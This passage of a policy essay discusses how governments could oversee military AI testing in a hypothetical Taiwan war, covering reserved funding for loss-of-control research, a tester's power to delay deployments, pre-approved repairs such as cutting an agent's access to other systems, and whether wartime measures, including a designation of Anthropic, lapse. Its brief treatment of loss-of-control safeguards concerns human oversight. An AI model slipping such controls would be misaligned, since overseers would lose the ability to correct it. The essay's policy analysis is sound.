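American testers would thus be more likely to have models but too little freedom to study them as they wished, while British testers would be more likely to have the opposite problem. Britain also has less reason to hurry, because it has no frontier developer of its own to push into the lead. The British government might therefore be able to take precautions that would be politically impossible in Washington. Its caution would help the rest of the world only if the institute had examined the models before the war or kept some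 access during it.

### What governments can settle in advance

Several choices that decide the Taiwan scenario are easier to make in peacetime. For example, a legislature could reserve a minimum sum for work on loss of control. A fixed sum would be better than a fixed share because it would survive both a budget cut and a sudden change of priorities. But it would need to rise with prices, and a determined government could still relabel military work as work on loss of control.

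Somebody also needs the authority to delay a deployment. A named tester could be allowed to hold one up for three days unless a commander overruled her in writing. The commander could still act in an emergency, but he would have to sign the decision. This rule would slow urgent work a little, and it would fail if commanders overruled every objection out of habit.

Contracts could deal with the problem of off-switches by having an agency approve certain repairs in advance, such as restoring a log or removing an agent's access to other systems. The developer would notify the agency and act at once. This would keep the military's protection against a supplier's veto without leaving a known fault in place while the developer waited for approval.

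Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of the memorandum into law, including money for independent evaluation and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A law would be harder for a president to abandon during a war. But Horowitz's doubt also applies to laws, because officials who feel free to ignore a memorandum may do the same with a statute. A permanent civilian testing body that publishes by default would help outsiders notice when officials ignored the law.

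### Whether wartime measures lapse

Governments often keep wartime powers and find new uses for them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for purposes such as conscription and rationing. Police were still asking to see them in December 1950, when a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The appeal judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government abolished the cards in 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

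An expiry date helps only if renewal takes some effort. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have found this easy, and more than 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, they were still renewing it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is stricter. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, so to keep them in force, ministers have to make new ones and win another vote.

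Anthropic's designation is an early test of whether wartime measures on AI outlast the fighting. Hegseth imposed it in March, saying the danger was urgent, and it remained in force through three months of ceasefire. The June memorandum has no end date either. Agencies must review their guidance every year, but the policy continues whatever they find. The only permission that expires is the waiver that lets an agency keep working with an offending company. Congress could make the penalty expire too, unless the Pentagon showed each year that a company it had blacklisted during a war was still dangerous.
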